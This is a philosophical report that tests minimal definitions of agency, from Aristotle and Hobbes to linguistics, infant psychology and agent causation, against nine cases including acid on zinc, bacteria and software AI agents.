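# Do software AI agents originate change? Testing minimal definitions of agency

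## The question and the cases used to test answers

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else. A corrosive agent, for example, eats away metal without intending to. In a narrower sense, an agent is someone who acts on purpose, like a person who turns on a light in order to read. Software companies now sell programs called "AI agents". Deciding which sense fits these programs requires knowing whether they start changes in the world or only pass on changes that began elsewhere, and whether a definition broad enough to include mindless things still excludes anything.

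The word was first used in English in its broad sense. The Oxford English Dictionary traces that use to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where the word meant "a force capable of acting on matter", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. The dictionary's general definition still covers both persons and things.

Philosophers have long paired the agent with a *patient*, the thing in which the agent brings about a change. Machamer, in *The Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, quotes Hobbes's version, which concerns only bodies: when one body pushes another and sets it moving, the first is the agent and the second the patient. Agency defined this broadly is "virtually everywhere", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts it, because whenever two things enter into a causal relationship, each can count as acting on the other.

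The same thing can be both agent and patient. If one billiard ball strikes a second and the second strikes a third, the second ball is patient to the first and agent to the third. It brings about a change in the third ball, but it only *transmits* that change, meaning that it passes on a change that began elsewhere. To *originate* a change is to be where the change starts. The broad sense of "agent" covers both, and much of the confusion over software comes from people moving from "it brought this about" to "it started this" without noticing that the second claim is stronger.

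### Agency as intentional action

Most philosophers of action use the word "agent" far more sparingly, for beings that perform intentional actions. These are things someone does on purpose, and we usually explain them by that individual's beliefs, desires or intentions. The idea goes back to Aristotle and Hume. Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) gave it the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception.

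On that conception, unintentional actions depend on intentional ones. Suppose a woman intentionally turns on a light and, by doing so, unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting him is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". A sneeze is not an action of hers, because it is not intentional under any description. The conception also links acting intentionally with acting for a reason, which in the simplest version means having a goal and a belief about how to reach it.

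Davidson added a causal account, now the standard theory, on which an action is intentional if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like his climber, who intends to rid himself of another man's weight by letting go of the rope. This intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Explaining what counts as "the right way" remains the theory's most persistent problem.

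Philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiating, or originating, an action, but they disagree about what initiating consists in. Defenders of the standard theory hold that an agent initiates an action when the agent's own intentions, or desires and beliefs, cause it. Their opponents hold that an agent can start something spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention, and that this power does not reduce to anything simpler. Both views draw on Aristotle, who described behaviour as self-movement, or movement with its source in the mover. Kieran Setiya, however, has argued that guiding an action one did not initiate can be enough for intentional agency.

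In the narrow sense, agency requires beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can have them. Those who follow Daniel Dennett think it is appropriate to attribute beliefs to something when doing so supports successful predictions, so they see no obvious obstacle to attributing beliefs to a program. Realists about mental states also require the right internal states, and it is far from obvious that programs have them. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which tries to sort AI systems into types, counts the standard theory's dependence on mental states as a significant shortcoming, because people can already observe so much agent-like behaviour in systems whose mental life is in doubt. A definition that required no mind would appeal mainly because it avoids this dispute.

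### What a software AI agent is

A software AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions, has software tools carry them out and receives the results. In current products the model is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, calls the model, runs the action it chooses (such as a web search or a file edit) and returns the result. The goal is usually an *assigned goal*, meaning one that comes from a user, operator or developer.

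The loop separates such a program from a chatbot that answers a question and stops. Kolt (2026) describes a shift from models that only produce content to models that take actions with limited human involvement, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 systems of this kind. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still specify most of the goals, while the systems form the sub-goals and carry out the plans. For example, a passenger chooses the destination and a self-driving car works out the route.

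The origin of the word "agent" in computing is a little uncertain. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle) reports that many accounts credit Oliver Selfridge's "Pandemonium" of 1958, while Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, names a 1973 paper as the first indexed publication to contain the term. That paper described "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", though the word later came to suggest initiative. Few AI researchers made agents an explicit subject until the 1990s, when the World Wide Web gave users more information than they could handle and software assistants looked like a way to cope.

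The best-known attempt to fix the meaning dates from those years. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. A system is an agent in the weak sense if it has four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly including people
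- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond

The stronger notion adds concepts usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. It resembles the narrow sense in philosophy, but the weak notion is not equivalent to the broad sense, because it requires goals and initiative, which acid lacks.

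Wooldridge and Jennings worried, with reason, that without some such discussion "agent" would become a "noise" term. A year earlier, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (1994), they had tried to build a definition from action alone. They began from what they called a tacit assumption, that agents originate actions which affect their environment and do not just let the environment affect them. They then took two terms that researchers often use for such action, autonomy (operating without direct intervention) and rationality (maximising some measure of performance). Almost anything counts as an autonomous rational agent under the resulting definition, including a transistor, the simplest electronic switch.

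So they turned to beliefs and desires, and met the same difficulty. In an example they took from Yoav Shoham, a light switch can be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits the switch's behaviour but is unnecessary, since anyone who knows how a switch works has a simpler account. They therefore reserved "agent" for systems whose *simplest* consistent description needs beliefs and desires, so whether a machine counts as an agent depends in part on how well the observer understands it.

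Thirty years later, Bent finds that the decay has happened. For example, she cites two papers from the same AI conference, one whose agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another whose agents are systems that learn to play hide and seek by trial and reward. She also contrasts two companies' definitions. Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own processes and tool use, while that of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that the model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. These definitions seem closer than Bent's contrast suggests, because in both, the model's output determines what the program does next, rather than a fixed list of instructions.

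As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum requirements. A system must make lasting, observable changes to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep and update some representation of the environment's state. The goals may be "externally specified or internally generated". Bent says she is not offering a new theory of agency, and she uses the word "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has these features so that she can leave the philosophical question aside. A program could therefore meet all three requirements without anyone having shown that it originates anything.

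### The argument

The worry that a transistor raises for computing generalises. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Agency is the capacity to originate change.
2. A definition of agency that includes bacteria cannot require a mind.
3. Without the requirement of a mind, every physical system seems to qualify.
4. So calling a piece of software an agent says nothing about it.

Each step has some support. The first draws on the widely shared view that agents initiate what they do, but most philosophers who hold that view would not accept that this is all there is to agency. The first step also uses "originate", which is more demanding than "bring about". If agency were only the capacity to bring about change, every billiard ball would have it.

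The test cases include bacteria because many people who study simple organisms want to count them as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who in 2009 defined minimal agency in terms of an organism's regulation of its exchanges with its surroundings, without mentioning mental states. This report uses *minimal definition* for any definition of agency that requires no mind, so that bacteria can satisfy it. Someone who thinks bacteria are not agents can reject such definitions and keep the narrow sense of agency. That position is reasonable, but it counts against it that simple organisms do seem to do things in a way that rocks do not. Accepting a minimal definition doesn't require rejecting the standard theory, which can be read as a theory of intentional agency only, leaving room for more basic kinds.

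The argument depends mostly on its third step, the claim that minimal definitions end up trivial. A *trivial definition* is one that every physical system satisfies. The transistor case suggests that the claim is right, and so does the history of the word in biology, where "agency" has come to cover far more things. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites Michael Levin's argument that even memories can count as agents. Other writers accept minimal agents but don't extend agency to everything. Chai and Railton grant the barest form of agency to single nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, because these have a disposition to initiate one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. They also see little reason to deny that a sponge larva that swims towards light, or a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, is an agent. But they consider a grain of sand tossed about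 by a current fundamentally different, even if it traces the same path as the larva. They evidently draw a line somewhere between the sand and the switch. However, *A Matter of Time* (2026), a proposal for a general theory of agency, reports no consensus on the threshold at which a self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

The conclusion is that software AI agents are agents on the same terms as everything else, so the label carries no information. If an engineer told her customers that her new program was an agent, they would learn only that it was a physical system.

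### The test cases

Nine cases are enough to test any definition. They range from things that almost nobody would call agents to one that everybody would.

- A falling rock, which dents whatever it lands on.
- Acid on zinc, where the acid eats away the metal.
- A hurricane, which draws energy from warm sea water and keeps its shape for days.
- A thermostat, which switches on a heater when the room is colder than its setting.
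- A self-moving oil droplet, which travels through water by means of its own chemistry, with nothing pushing it.
- A bacterium, which swims towards food.
- A scheduled script, a short fixed program that copies files at two o'clock every night.
- A software AI agent, which a user has told to repair a faulty program and has left to run.
- A person, who turns on a light in order to read.

The hurricane and the oil droplet are hard cases for definitions that rely on self-maintenance or self-movement, since both have something of the sort and neither is alive. The script is a comparison for the software AI agent because it runs on the same kind of computer, also acts while its owner is asleep, and also changes files. If a definition admits the script and the AI agent on the same grounds, the property it identifies has nothing to do with the AI model.

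How the steps depend on one another determines the order in which to check them. Step 1 is a claim about what a word means, so the check starts with ordinary usage. Next is the difference between originating a change and transmitting one, which has to be clear enough to apply to acid and a rock before it is applied to a program. Step 3 comes before step 2 because it matters little whether bacteria count as agents if a definition that doesn't require a mind also counts the rock as one. If it does, the next thing to try is adding conditions that include the bacterium and exclude the acid, along with formal tests of whether describing a system as an agent predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description would. Step 4 depends on all of these checks. It also requires facts about software that no definition can supply: what starts a software AI agent, what keeps it running, and whether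 a goal that someone else assigned can count as the agent's own.

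## What people ordinarily count as an agent

Step 1 of the argument is that agency is the capacity to originate change. If this is common sense, it should show in how people talk about doers and in which moving objects they see as acting. Linguists have studied the first and psychologists the second, and their results only partly fit the premise.

### Linguistic tests for agents

Linguists call the part a thing plays in an event its *semantic role*. *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (Levin, 2019) notes that they have been trying to list these roles since the Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini. They still disagree about what counts as an agent. *Some thoughts on agentivity* (Cruse, 1973) gives the verb "see" as an example. John Lyons counted its subject as agentive, Charles Fillmore gave that subject a different role, and Jeffrey Gruber classed the whole verb as non-agentive.

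English grammar doesn't help identify agents, because very different things can be the subject of the same verb. Alexiadou and Schäfer, in *Instrument Subjects Are Agents or Causers*, start from three sentences: "John broke the window", "The hammer broke the window" and "The storm broke the window". Linguists usually call John an agent, the hammer an instrument and the storm a causer. Alexiadou and Schäfer argue that subjects like these have only two roles, agent and causer, and that an instrument in subject position behaves like one or the other.

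Linguists separate the roles by changing the sentence and checking whether it still sounds right. "John deliberately broke the window" does, but "The storm deliberately broke the window" sounds right only in a story where storms can have intentions. The same is true of the acid and the key. Adding a purpose, such as "in order to get in", usually gives the same result.

Another test is to change the verb. A bullet can kill a protester, but it can't assassinate one, because "assassinate" requires a subject who acts on purpose. Ježek (2025), in *Lexical vs. compositional Agency*, uses this contrast and others to sort verbs, drawing on more than 12 billion words of Italian from the web. Some verbs, like "murder", "repair" and "polish", require an agent. Others, like "die" and "fall", normally exclude one. A third group, including "kill", "hit" and "sink", allows both, and we use the rest of the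 sentence to tell whether the subject is an agent. For example, we assume that a footballer who hits the ball meant to, but that one who hits the crossbar didn't.

Even verbs that call for an agent can be used without one in some contexts. Installing something is normally deliberate, but people inadvertently install viruses on their computers.

These tests are much better at detecting purpose than at detecting what starts a change. This is partly by design, since Ježek defines an agent as an animate, sentient being that acts voluntarily and has a goal, and assumes that inanimate subjects are not agents. The results are therefore not evidence against calling acid an agent in the broad sense. They show that speakers also have a narrower notion of agent and that grammar reflects it.

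Something can also pass the purpose test without having a purpose in mind. We can say that a beaver cut down a tree to build a dam, and Ježek notes growing scientific support for treating animal behaviour as intentional. But we can also say that the heart pumps blood in order to supply the organs with oxygen, though nobody thinks the heart intends anything. Here "in order to" gives the heart's function. It can also give someone else's purpose, such as the programmer's in "The script runs at two in the morning in order to keep the network free during the day".

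### Doing something without meaning to

The most permissive test, which Cruse used, is whether a sentence can be rephrased as "What X did was ...". "What the wind did was to blow the tree down" passes, and so does Cruse's other example, "What the computer is doing is calculating the correlation coefficient". English speakers already said that computers do things in 1973, long before anyone sold AI agents, so the fact that "The agent fixed the bug" sounds natural today is very weak evidence that software agents originate change.

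Here is roughly how the nine test cases fare in English.

| Test case | "What it did was ..." | "deliberately" | "in order to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | natural | odd | odd |
| Acid on zinc | natural | odd | odd |
| Hurricane | natural | odd | odd |
| Thermostat | natural | odd | natural, for its designer's purpose |
| Oil droplet | natural | odd | odd |
| Bacterium | natural | odd | natural, for a biological function |
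| Scheduled script | natural | odd | natural, for its author's purpose |
| Software AI agent | natural | disputed | natural, but whose purpose is disputed |
| Person | natural | natural | natural, for the person's own purpose |

All nine pass the first test. The test excludes only a thing's role in a particular event. "What the zinc did was get dissolved by the acid" sounds wrong, but if the same piece of zinc fell off a shelf and dented the floor, it would have done something.

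Cruse's explanation was that several different features can make a thing a doer. *Agentivity Decomposition*, a summary of his analysis, lists four, any one of which is enough to pass the test:

- volitive: the sentence states or implies an act of will
- effective: the thing exerts force because of its position, motion or energy, like a bullet that smashes something
- initiative: the thing starts an action by giving a command
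- agentive: the thing uses its own internal energy, like a man running

The rock qualifies through its motion alone. "Initiative" sounds like the origination in step 1, but it is narrower because it covers only commands. Cruse discusses the sentence "John marched the prisoners", in which John gives the order and the prisoners walk using their own energy. Linguists disagreed about whether the prisoners count as agents there, though both they and John have some claim to the word, on different grounds. The software AI agent looks similar because a user gives the order and the program does the work, so it is unsurprising that people's intuitions about it conflict.

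### Agents by degree

David Dowty (1991) gave up on a single definition of the agent role. He proposed a cluster of properties that together make a good example of one, much as flying and having feathers make a good example of a bird. Levin sets out his list:

- voluntary involvement in the event
- sentience or perception
- causing an event or a change of state in another participant
- movement relative to another participant
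- existing independently of the event, which Dowty included only tentatively

In Dowty's scheme, a typical agent has a will, is sentient, causes a change, moves, and exists before the event. The participant for which the verb's meaning guarantees the most of these properties becomes the subject. "Assassinate" guarantees all of them for its subject, which is why assassins are such clear agents. "See" guarantees sentience but neither will nor causing a change. An instrument causes a change and moves but isn't sentient. Acid acting on zinc causes a change and exists beforehand, so it has some of an agent's properties but is a poor example of one. Dowty thought sentience was a matter of degree, and mentioned computers and intelligent animals as illustrations.

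Origination is not on the list. The middle billiard ball, which only transmits a push, moves and causes a change in the next ball, so it has every property that the first ball has. Linguists have since tried to find one idea behind the cluster. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig suggested control over how the situation unfolds, and Beatrice Primus suggested causal dependence. Neither requires the change to begin with the agent. (A guard who takes over a runaway train and steers it into a siding controls what happens next without having started it.)

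*Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (*Cognition*, 2006) examines whether Dowty's properties reflect how people ordinarily think or belong only to linguists' theories. Participants rated the subjects of ordinary transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects on these properties. Subjects also received more agent-like ratings in nonsense sentences, such as "The rom mecked the zarg", which tested whether people infer the properties from grammar alone. So part of the impression that a program is an agent may come from making it the subject of an active verb.

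### Things that generate their own force

The best linguistic evidence for something like step 1 comes from languages that restrict the subjects of causal sentences more than English does. Wolff, Jeon and Li (2009), in *Causers in English, Korean, and Chinese and the individuation of events*, observe that "The knife cut the bread" and "The key opened the door" are acceptable in English and Chinese but not in Korean. They hypothesized that languages like Korean require the subject of such a sentence to be able to initiate the causal chain.

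Twenty English speakers first rated to what extent various things generate their own energy or force. Korean, Chinese and English speakers then judged 30 sentences about physical changes, all with inanimate subjects. Some subjects, like a natural force or a microwave oven, were "self-energizing", and others, like a knife, were not. Speakers of all three languages preferred sentences with self-energizing subjects, and the preference was strongest among Korean speakers.

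A later experiment, reported in *Cross-Linguistic Constraints on Subjecthood in Causative Psych Verbs*, extended the idea to verbs about feelings. In it, 44 Korean, 46 Chinese and 29 English speakers rated how natural sentences sounded in their own language, from 0 to 4. The sentences came in pairs, one with a person as the subject and one with a thing, such as "The husband will surprise the wife" and "The ring will surprise the wife". Chinese and English speakers rated both kinds about equally. Korean speakers gave sentences with things as subjects a mean of 2.76, clearly below their ratings for sentences with people. Every other group mean on the test sentences was at least 3.38.

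The Korean speakers' score of 2.76 is still well above the 0.53 they gave to deliberately faulty sentences, so this looks more like a preference than a rule. The experiment also can't show which property matters, because the subjects that could act voluntarily were mostly the same ones that generate their own energy. *Cross-Linguistic Constraints on Subjecthood in Causative Psych Verbs* suggests testing storms and alarms, which have energy but no will. All the sentences were also in the future tense, and "will" may itself suggest intention, which might have led the Korean speakers to rate the sentences about rings lower.

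The difference between Koreans and Americans may concern what can be a grammatical subject, and it does not show that they have different ideas of what causes what. Presumably Korean speakers know that keys open doors. The usual explanation is that Korean marks the subject with an ending, while English relies mainly on word order and so has to let many kinds of participant come first.

Still, the preference appeared in all three languages for physical changes, which suggests that people do treat having one's own power as important. Having one's own power is close to originating a change, but it isn't the same. A microwave counts as self-energizing because nothing outside has to push it along once it is running, yet it uses electricity from a power station and starts when someone presses a button. By that standard, a computer running an AI agent would presumably count too, and so would the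 same computer running the script that copies files every night. The standard therefore excludes a key but doesn't distinguish the AI agent from the script.

### Seeing agency in movement

People also attribute agency to what they see before they describe it. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed undergraduates an animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around, into and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about people, usually describing the large triangle as a bully, and a couple wrote about birds. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and showed a third group of 44 the film in reverse.

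None of those shapes originated anything, because Heider and Simmel had moved cut-outs and photographed them. The students presumably knew that triangles can't bully anyone, but the shapes still seemed to them like agents.

David Premack (1990) proposed that this kind of perception starts in infancy. On his theory, infants divide objects into those that move by themselves and those that move only when something else moves them, and they see the first kind as having intentions. Of the proposals about ordinary thinking, this comes closest to step 1, since a self-propelled object's motion seems to start inside it.

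Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested whether five-month-olds would treat a self-propelled box as having a goal. The infants watched the box repeatedly approach one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the box went to the object it had not approached before, even though it took the same path as before. Longer looking usually indicates surprise, so they seem to have expected the box to keep its goal. A box has no face or limbs, and infants that young have had little time to learn about machines.

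Besides self-propulsion, infants respond to objects that change shape, follow irregular paths, cause things at a distance or take turns with another object. No single one of these cues is necessary or sufficient. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animated circle that reached another circle by jumping over an obstacle. When the obstacle was gone, these infants expected the circle to go straight. Infants who had seen it jump with nothing in the way did not. Both groups saw a circle that moved by itself, but only the first group saw movement that made sense as an efficient way of reaching something.

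Even in the first year of life, the idea of an agent seems to have two ingredients, moving by oneself and pursuing a goal sensibly. They usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. A self-moving oil droplet has the first, and an observer who saw it pass through a maze would be tempted to attribute the second to it as well, whatever chemistry caused the movement.

### Agency as self-control and planning

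Psychologists also use "agency" for something much more demanding. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared pairs of characters on mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain. The 13 characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The ratings on 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called "experience" (hunger, fear, pain and the like) and "agency" (self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought).

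On this scale, God scores very high on agency and low on experience. A baby has the reverse profile, and the robot has middling agency with hardly any experience. A baby who kicks off a blanket has started something, and so has a frog that jumps, yet both score low on agency. The scale measures how capable people think a character's mind is. A high agency score for a chatbot would show that people think it can plan, but not whether they think it originates anything.

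Research on large language models has found the same two dimensions. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate a language model's capacity for consciousness and other mental states, then make a series of decisions that they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Participants who attributed more intelligence to the model, such as reasoning and planning, took more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took, if anything, less. People evidently don't use a single scale to judge how much of a mind an AI has. But following advice is a measure of trust, and people often trust instruments, such as compasses, that nobody considers agents.

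Linguistics has no standard set of semantic roles that includes an "artificial agent" either, as far as Ježek knows, even though people now routinely describe computers and robots as acting on their behalf. The existing alternatives are roles like "effector", for a participant that brings something about without necessarily willing or instigating it. That would suit a scheduled script quite well, but it leaves out a program's ability to pick its own next step, which is the feature that made people want a new word.

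### Several notions, and what they can settle

People ordinarily use several notions of an agent. Speakers will say that almost anything did something, but they prefer, mildly in English and more strongly in Korean, that a doer have its own power. Observers, including infants, respond to movement that seems to start by itself and to movement that makes sense as a way of reaching a goal. People also use a stricter notion, expressed by "deliberately" and close to the philosophers' narrow sense, in which an agent means to do what it does.

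Step 1 describes one ordinary notion of an agent, the one closest to self-propulsion. Ordinary usage also includes a more permissive notion, so step 1 is too strong as an account of what it takes to be a doer, but it mentions neither goals nor intentions and is therefore too weak as an account of full-blown agency. A defender of step 1 can still offer it as a proposal about which notion deserves attention, which seems fair, but can't then appeal to common sense to support it.

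The word "agent" can also mean either a role that something takes on in an event or a kind of thing. According to Ježek, linguists use it the first way, while builders of formal classifications often use it the second way. One such classification defines agents as physical objects with intentions, beliefs and desires, so a person is still an agent when asleep. "AI agent" also names a kind of thing, since the product keeps its name when it is switched off. Acid in a sealed bottle is an agent only in the sense that it *could* eat something away. Evidence that a program once played the role of agent, for instance by deleting a file, doesn't show that it is that kind of thing.

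Usage can establish what people mean by a word, and show that two of them are talking past each other, but not whether the thing they are describing has the property they have in mind. In Tsova-Tush, a language of the Caucasus, a verb for losing one's footing and falling means "slide", which the person controls, when the subject has one ending, and "slip", which the person doesn't control, when it has another. Every speaker knows which ending goes with which meaning, but to choose the right one they have to find out whether the person was in control.

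## Telling the start of a change from its transmission

Almost everything that starts a change does so because something else set it off, so we need a rule about where a chain of causes begins before we can say what "originates" a change. Most of the philosophers who proposed such a rule were thinking about people. The rules are easier to understand when applied to sticks, billiard balls and acid, because nobody is tempted to credit those with a will.

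### Sticks, stones and billiard balls

In Book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a power as a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing considered as another. When a doctor treats himself, for example, he acts as a doctor on himself as a patient. Aristotle's examples of powers include heat and the art of building, so a source of change need not have a mind.

In Book VIII of the *Physics*, Aristotle described a man pushing a stone with a stick. The stick moves the stone only because the hand moves the stick, and the hand moves only because the man moves it, but nothing else needs to push the man. Like the middle billiard ball, the stick only transmits a push. Aristotle also denied that a falling stone moves itself, because whatever can start itself moving should be able to stop itself too. Yet he didn't treat animals as absolute beginnings of change. He observed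 that their surroundings act on their bodies all the time, and that some of the resulting changes set off thoughts or desires, which then move the whole animal.

John Locke called the power to produce change active and the power to undergo it passive. A ball that sets another ball moving, he wrote, "only communicates the motion it had received from another", and loses as much motion as the second ball gains. He concluded that we get only an obscure idea of active power from watching bodies, and a clear one from finding that we can move a resting limb just by willing it.

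Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century view was stricter. According to Bianchi's *La causalité agentive (A)* (2024), he held that only beings with a will and intelligence have active power, and that every change has such a being as its cause. People, angels or God would then cause every change in the universe, including the rusting of a nail.

Hyman argues in *Three Fallacies about Action* that Locke's distinction between producing motion and transferring it is specious. When a bus driver transfers children, the same children get off as got on. Motion isn't a thing that could stay the same in this way, so when one ball hits another, it makes no sense to ask whether the second receives the same motion the first lost. Locke could answer that the total quantity of motion stays the same, so nothing new has appeared. But the total quantity of energy also stays the same when a person raises an arm, so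 by that standard people only transmit motion too, and would need a miracle to produce any.

This seems decisive against Locke's test, though some other test might do better. Hyman sees no need for one, because he thinks that one ball does bring about the other's motion and that bringing about a change is all it takes to act. On his account, the middle ball acts just as the player does, and to originate a change is just to cause it.

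### Acid on zinc

*Agents and their Actions* (Alvarez and Hyman, 1998), the best-known defence of inanimate agents, rests on the same view. It holds that to act is to exercise a causal power, so oxygen acts when it rusts iron. The paper argues against Richard Taylor, among others. Taylor argued that inanimate things are only ever acted upon, because it is never "up to" a volume of acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc.

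Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to use its power. In their view, the acid is an agent because it has the power and uses it. The man who drops the zinc into the acid is a different kind of agent, because he can choose whether to do so, and choose for a reason. They add that inanimate things would still be agents even if something else always had to cause them to act. Reid would have denied that the acid has a power at all, since he held that "Power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it", and acid cannot refrain.

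In the broad sense of "agent", Alvarez and Hyman seem to be right. Whether the acid *originates* anything is a further question, and in the chemistry the two substances are more nearly equal than the phrase "acid dissolves zinc" suggests. With hydrochloric acid, the reaction is:

Zn + 2HCl → ZnCl₂ + H₂

Each zinc atom gives up two electrons and goes into solution. Two hydrogen ions from the acid take those electrons and join to form a molecule of hydrogen gas. The chloride takes no part in the exchange. A 0.65-gram piece of zinc contains about 0.01 moles of atoms (a mole is the chemist's unit for counting them), so it yields about 0.01 moles of hydrogen. A mole of gas fills roughly 24 litres at room temperature, so the hydrogen fills about 0.24 litres.

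Chemists call the hydrogen ion the *oxidising agent* because it takes electrons from the zinc, and they call the zinc the *reducing agent* because it gives electrons to the hydrogen. Each is the agent of the change in the other and the patient of the change in itself. Alvarez and Hyman compare this to a boxer who both lands and takes punches. But the boxer's punches are separate events, whereas a single transfer of electrons accounts for both chemical changes, and neither could happen without the other.

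So it is hard to see how either substance could start the reaction. The zinc and the acid sat in their containers, and nothing happened until someone brought them together. That person set the reaction off, but she determined very little about it. The same amount of gas would have come off if she had dropped the zinc from twice the height or knocked it in by accident. Copper would have produced no gas, because it doesn't react with hydrochloric acid, and almost nothing would have happened to the zinc if the beaker had held water.

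The reaction therefore depended on the acid and the zinc, and hardly at all on what put them together. The middle billiard ball's effect, by contrast, depends on what strikes it, since the third ball moves off faster if the first hits the middle one harder. It is most natural to say that the acid and the zinc originate the reaction jointly. Alvarez and Hyman's view permits this, since they allow that several agents can together cause a single event.

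### The dilemma about prior causes

A difficulty for this answer is that someone dropped the zinc, so the reaction had a prior cause. If originating a change requires having no prior cause, a bacterium originates nothing. It swims towards food because molecules from the food bind to receptors on its surface, and it exists only because another bacterium divided. People would probably originate nothing either, since so much of what they do has causes in their upbringing, habits and perceptions.

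The best candidate for an originator would be something like a radium atom, because on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing triggers its decay at the moment it decays. If a radium atom meets the requirement and a woman who decides to emigrate doesn't, the requirement does not capture what people mean by agency.

If originating a change instead requires only being a cause of it, all nine test cases pass, from the falling rock to the person. The middle billiard ball also passes, although it was supposed to be the standard example of something that doesn't originate change.

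The comparison of zinc with copper suggests an intermediate criterion, by which a system could count as originating a change to the extent that its own make-up, rather than whatever triggered the change, determines which change occurs. This doesn't require a first cause. Alvarez and Hyman cite a similar remark by Rom Harré and Edward Madden, that mentioning a thing's internal states emphasises its agency, while mentioning its external circumstances emphasises its passivity. The stick and the middle ball score low on the criterion. A falling rock scores somewhat higher, because its weight and hardness affect the dent, but the height of its fall does too.

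This graded reading preserves the distinction between originating and transmitting, but it does little to help count bacteria as agents while excluding acid. The acid and zinc score very high on it, as does a mousetrap, which snaps shut in the same way whatever touches it. The score also depends on where we draw the boundary, since the beaker as a whole originates the reaction more fully than the acid does. A reading of "originate" that separates the bacterium from the acid must require more than this one does, without requiring a first cause.

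### Causation by a system's own states

Under the standard theory of action, a person can start a change even if the desires, beliefs or intentions that cause the action have causes of their own. If a woman turns on a light to read a novel, she is the one who turns it on, even if a review made her want to read the novel.

The theory does not require a first cause, and it excludes acid because acid has no desires. However, on most views it excludes the bacterium for the same reason. Dropping the requirement that the states be mental would let the bacterium back in, but the theory would then cover far too much, since the acid's strength is a state of the acid and the rock's momentum is a state of the rock.

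The word "own" also raises a difficulty. In a case that Bianchi describes, a device in someone's brain detects each intention she forms and then moves her body to carry it out. Her arm would not have moved without the intention, yet it seems that the device moved it and she did not. The states that cause a movement can be inside a system, and even belong to it, without the system acting. The problem is worse for a mindless system, because it has no intention to compare the movement with.

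### Causation by the agent itself

Taylor and Roderick Chisholm concluded in the 1960s that states and events would never be enough to explain agency. They revived Reid's idea that a person can cause something directly, and that this isn't reducible to one event causing another. On Chisholm's view, each of us is an unmoved mover when we act. He called an agent's production of a change within itself *immanent* causation, and contrasted it with *transeunt* causation, in which one thing acts on another.

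Chisholm at first assumed that no event could be caused by both an agent and another event. Since events in the brain cause our limbs to move, he concluded that we directly cause the brain events, not the movements. He then had to deny that any earlier events caused those brain events, which, as Bianchi notes, is not very plausible.

Timothy O'Connor defends a milder version in *Agent causation* (1995), describing people as "not wholly moved movers". In the theory as he developed it, a person's reasons incline her towards an action without making it inevitable, and she determines whether to take it. This fits the dilemma better than Chisholm's view because it lets an agent have prior causes and still contribute something those causes did not.

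Critics have objected to the idea that a person or thing can be a cause. C. D. Broad argued in 1952 that a cause must explain why its effect happened when it did. If a woman turns on a light at nine, her existence cannot explain the timing, because she exists all day. O'Connor and Randolph Clarke answer that she exercised her power at nine. But Carl Ginet pointed out that nothing about the woman as such explains why she exercised it at nine rather than ten.

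Helen Steward gives a better answer by arguing that different kinds of cause explain different things. *Movers* are things, such as people, knives and acid. *Makers-happen* are events, such as a stabbing. *Matterers* are facts, such as how deep the wound was. A sheriff wants to know who killed the victim and with what, while a coroner wants to know about the blow and the injuries. We identify the mover to learn what brought the effect about, and we can cite an event to explain its timing.

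Her distinction also explains why the question "What started the reaction in the beaker?" seems to have two good answers. It can be a question about the movers, which were the acid and the zinc, or about the event that made the reaction happen when it did, which was the drop.

Donald Davidson's 1971 objection is about what it could mean for an agent to cause an action. If the causing is an event separate from the action, and is itself an action, the agent has to cause it too, and so on without end. If it is a separate event but not an action, the agent has caused something without doing anything. If it isn't a separate event, "she caused her action" tells us no more than "she did it".

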